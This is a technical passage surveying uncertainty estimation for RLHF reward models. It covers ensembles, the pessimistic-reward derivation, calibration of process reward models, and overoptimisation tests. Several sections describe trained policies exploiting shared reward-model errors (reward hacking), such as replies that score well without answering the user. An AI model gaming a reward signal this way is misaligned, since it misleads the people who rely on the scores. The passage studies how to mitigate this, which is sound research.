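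As with the steps of a long episode, averaging over prompts removes only independent errors. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers, for example, makes the same error on many prompts. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.03 when the errors are independent, but 0.32 when the errors of any two answers have a correlation of 0.1.

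Training requires a score for each answer, so cautious scores are a natural signal. It is better to judge the finished policy by averaging each ensemble member's scores separately and then comparing the averages.

### Scores without a common zero

Like the networks in the Atari ensemble, reward models have no common zero, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its comparisons. One model might score two answers 2 and 1, while another scores them 12 and 11. The preference is the same, but each answer's score appears very uncertain, and taking the minimum selects the first model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* points out that medians and minimums across an ensemble are meaningless unless the constants match, and adds a training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

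*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same kind of penalty for its ensembles. One could also subtract each model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant exactly. The remaining uncertainty is about how much better or worse the new answer is than the reference, much like baseline regret in BROIL.

### Ensembles, Bayesian last layers and quantile outputs

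Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use ensembles whose members share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several linear output layers on one shared encoder and takes the lowest of their scores. When members share features, differences between their scores cannot reveal what those features miss. The frozen Atari features had the same limitation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added throughout a network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers.

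A Bayesian last layer puts a Gaussian posterior on the network's final-layer weights. If z is the network's internal representation of an answer, the score has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H is larger in directions where the comparisons are more informative. *RewardUQ* simplifies H by giving every comparison a weight of 1. The exact Bradley–Terry weight is never more than ¼, so the simplification makes the standard deviation at most half the correct value in directions where the data dominate the prior. Multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant can partly compensate.

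A network can also output quantiles directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adjusts these quantiles on held-out data with conformal prediction, then uses the uncertainty to stabilise GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to each prompt. The adjustment normally relies on new answers resembling the held-out ones, but training moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers, which is the problem that motivates the paper. Quantiles for individual answers also do not capture how errors correlate across answers, so they cannot give a quantile of the policy's value.

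*RewardUQ* compared dropout, a Bayesian last layer and two types of ensemble. It used three preference datasets for training and RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, for testing. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble of small output networks on one of the training sets. Model size and the starting network mattered most. Methods that keep the main network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model.

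All the methods had similarly small calibration errors, but the error measure for the bounds counts only bounds that fail. A model that always gave 0 and 1 as its bounds on the preference probability would have no error but would be useless, like the loose bounds on policy loss in the gridworlds. The paper therefore also counts how often a model picks the right one of two answers and its intervals for them do not overlap. The paper did not use any of the models to train a policy.

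### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single cautious score from a distribution p over an answer's reward. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with any distribution Q, but pays η times the KL divergence between them. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + η KL(Q ‖ p) }.

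Let Q\* be the distribution proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/η), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence from Q to Q\* and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + η KL(Q ‖ p) = η KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − η ln E_p[exp(−r/η)].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q\*. The minimum is therefore

r̃ = −η ln E_p[exp(−r/η)].

This is the entropic risk measure, which Javed and colleagues also tried in PG-BROIL. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/η + σ²/(2η²)), and the result simplifies to

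r̃ = μ − σ²/(2η).

Hahami and colleagues show how this formula relates to three rules that Coste and colleagues had tested. The pessimistic reward approaches the first rule, the ensemble's mean, as η becomes very large, and the second, the ensemble's lowest score, as η goes to zero. The third rule, the mean minus a constant times the variance, is the Gaussian version of the formula with a freely chosen constant.

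The minus sign comes from choosing to guard against an adversary, not from uncertainty alone. The same paper also derives a Bayesian version that averages exp(r/η) over the possible rewards. For Gaussian rewards, the score is then μ + σ²/(2η), so uncertainty raises it.

The pessimistic reward is not a quantile either. For a Gaussian, it is lower than the 5% quantile whenever σ is more than 3.29η. Coste and colleagues mostly used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their PPO tests. With η set to that value, the pessimistic reward would be below the 5% quantile for any standard deviation above 0.033. The formula would also multiply the variance by 50, whereas a multiplier of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues use the same η for the policy and the adversary for simplicity, but note that the two values can differ.

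#### A penalty that reverses a ranking

Suppose ten ensemble members score two answers. Eight give answer A a score of 3, and two give it −2. Five give answer B a score of 1, and five give it 2.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Pessimistic reward, η = 1 | −0.42 | 1.38 |
| Gaussian formula, η = 1 | −0.22 | 1.36 |
| Pessimistic reward, η = 0.5 | −1.20 | 1.28 |
| Gaussian formula, η = 0.5 | −2.44 | 1.22 |
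| Lowest score | −2.00 | 1.00 |

Answer A has the higher mean, but B has the higher pessimistic reward when η is below a threshold between 4 and 5. If training starts from a model that is equally likely to write either answer and η is 1, the best policy for the mean score writes A 1.6 times as often as B, while the best policy for the pessimistic reward writes B six times as often as A.

At η = 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives A a score of −2.44, although no member scored it below −2. The members' scores form two separate groups, which a Gaussian fits poorly. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to a single low score when η is small. But a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71% even when the scores are Gaussian.

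#### What the formula needs

The formula requires the reward model to provide a calibrated distribution over rewards, which a single network trained on comparisons does not. The penalty is proportional to the variance, so if the standard deviation is half what it should be, the penalty is only a quarter of what it should be.

Hahami and colleagues suggest improving calibration by recording how strongly a judge prefers an answer, because an ordinary comparison looks the same whether the judge is 51% or 99% confident. They do not test the pessimistic reward in training.

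### Calibrating scores for steps of reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. One can read each score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from that point. Unlike human approval, this probability is easy to measure, because researchers can have the model finish the solution many times and count the correct answers. Process reward models are therefore among the few real systems whose calibration researchers can check directly.

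#### Quantile regression in 2025

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weak language models and hard problems. To correct this, they measured success rates starting from many partial solutions to 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability, and trained it with a version of the pinball loss.

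They tested the method on MATH500 and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition. The table gives the mean squared difference between predicted and measured success probabilities.

| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
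| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Three standard corrections generally did worse. Each adjusts all scores with one fixed curve, so two questions with the same score get the same correction, even if that score is far too high for one and about right for the other.

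The improvement is real but less consistent than the paper says. On MATH500, a measure that gives every range of predictions equal weight got worse for two of the six language models. The smallest error in the table was easy to achieve because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so a reward model that always predicted failure would be almost right. These figures use the median prediction, so they do not show how often the true probability falls below the 10% quantile.

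Park and colleagues use that lower quantile to decide how many answers to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one correct answer with probability C takes ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) attempts. For C = 0.99, that is 2 attempts at p = 0.9 and 44 at p = 0.1. If the reward model's estimate is 0.9 but the true probability is 0.1, sampling stops after two attempts, which have only a 19% chance of including a correct answer.

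Their results on MATH500 show the same effect. Llama-3.2-1B solved 48% of the problems when it always generated 64 answers per question. With the original scores, the method generated about one answer per question, and the model solved 23%. With the corrected quantile, it solved 46% while generating 64% as many answers as the baseline of 64 per question. The other five models generated 23% to 36% as many answers as that baseline, and their accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

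#### A Bayesian method from October 2026

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of error. The reward model may predict badly even for the language model that produced its training data. It may also predict badly when used with a weaker language model, which fails more often from the same point.

Their method, BayesianPRM, addresses the causes in separate stages. An ensemble of 20 output layers predicts the success probability. A small network trained on held-out solutions then sets each member's weight at each step. Finally, the method multiplies each weight by exp(−score/0.05) and takes the weighted average of the scores. If two members with equal weights give scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the lower score gets 98% of the final weight and the result is 0.704.

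This reweighting is the adversary's Q\* from the pessimistic reward, but the method uses the average under Q\* without the KL term. For a Gaussian, that would double the penalty to σ²/η.

The researchers trained on about 400,000 examples of visual reasoning and tested on four benchmarks of problems with images. For each benchmark, they measured success rates from 1,000 partial solutions. The language model InternVL3-8B finished each one 16 times, and another language model marked the answers. The new scores had an average squared error of 0.173, compared with 0.209 for an ordinary process reward model. Using them to choose the best of 16 answers gave 56.5% accuracy instead of 55.0%.

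BayesianPRM was also compared with the 2025 method and the three standard corrections. This time, every method could use held-out success rates measured with InternVL3-8B itself.

| Method | Squared error | Part due to overestimation | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianPRM | 0.123 | 0.110 | 56.8% |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.151 | 56.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.224 | 55.1% |
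| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.244 | 54.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.261 | 54.4% |

BayesianPRM's squared error is 26% lower than that of quantile regression, but its accuracy is less than one point higher. This is unsurprising because choosing the best answer depends only on the order of the scores. Qiao and colleagues also had to write their own version of the 2025 method for problems with images, so its developers might have got better results with it.

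BayesianPRM's error fell from 0.173 to 0.123 when its held-out data came from the language model under test. This drop was larger than the method's improvement over an ordinary process reward model in the main test, so measuring success rates with the right language model may matter more than using a sophisticated method to make the estimates cautious. The best strength for the final reweighting varied between benchmarks. BayesianPRM produces a cautious estimate, not a lower bound that holds with a stated probability.

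### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Most controlled tests of overoptimisation date from 2023. Coste and colleagues used their gold model to compare pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained five smaller reward models on these comparisons, each with a different random seed. They trained a policy on the ensemble's mean score, lowest score, or mean minus a variance penalty, and measured the result with the gold model. Because human judges often disagree, they repeated the experiment with 25% of the comparisons reversed.

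With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, neither of the cautious rules led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the judgements contained errors. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than a single reward model, by about 30% without such errors and about 75% with them.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules alone reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's gold score.

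These conditions favour ensembles, because reversing judgements at random adds noise to the data but no consistent error for the reward models to learn. Human judges, however, can share a bias, such as a preference for confident or long answers, which every model in the ensemble then learns.

*Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons instead of a gold model's. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, it pretrained five language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. It judged the resulting policies with a larger reward model. Because that model had learned from the same data, it also used a separate language model as a judge. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds did best. But taking the lowest score in an ensemble was generally worse than using the mean, the median, or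 the mean minus one standard deviation.

Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute and for other ways to use ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, builds reward uncertainty into policy training and obtains it either from an ensemble or by prompting a language model. Better calibration in a comparison like *RewardUQ* does not show that training on the scores will produce a better policy, so researchers still need to repeat the gold-model tests on current reward models.

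### When every member makes the same mistake

Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar answers can still disagree badly after training has changed the policy. In *Helping or Herding?*, the held-out accuracy of the 25 reward models of each size for a task had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Disagreement grew further during RLHF, particularly with a weak KL penalty. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, but partly because they overrated the same answers.

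An ensemble's spread reflects only the errors that its members do not share. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the expected variance between members is (1 − ρ)σ². With ρ = 0.8, a variance penalty is only a fifth as large as it should be. Adding more members of the same kind would make the variance estimate more precise but would not correct this shortfall.

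When all members overrate an answer by the same amount, there is no variance to penalize, and even the lowest score is too high. *Helping or Herding?* gives an example in which every member scored a long reply positively even though it did not answer the user. Policies exploited several such errors. Summaries became too short when the training target was factual accuracy and too long when it was overall quality, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. The idle Seaquest policy was a similar case, since nearly every sampled reward function scored it favorably.

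Checking a policy with another reward model has the same limitation. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues trained a policy with one reward model and scored it with another that had been trained on different comparisons. The gap between the two models' scores grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Helping or Herding?* argues that this gap may have understated the amount of reward hacking, because both reward models had the same pretraining data.
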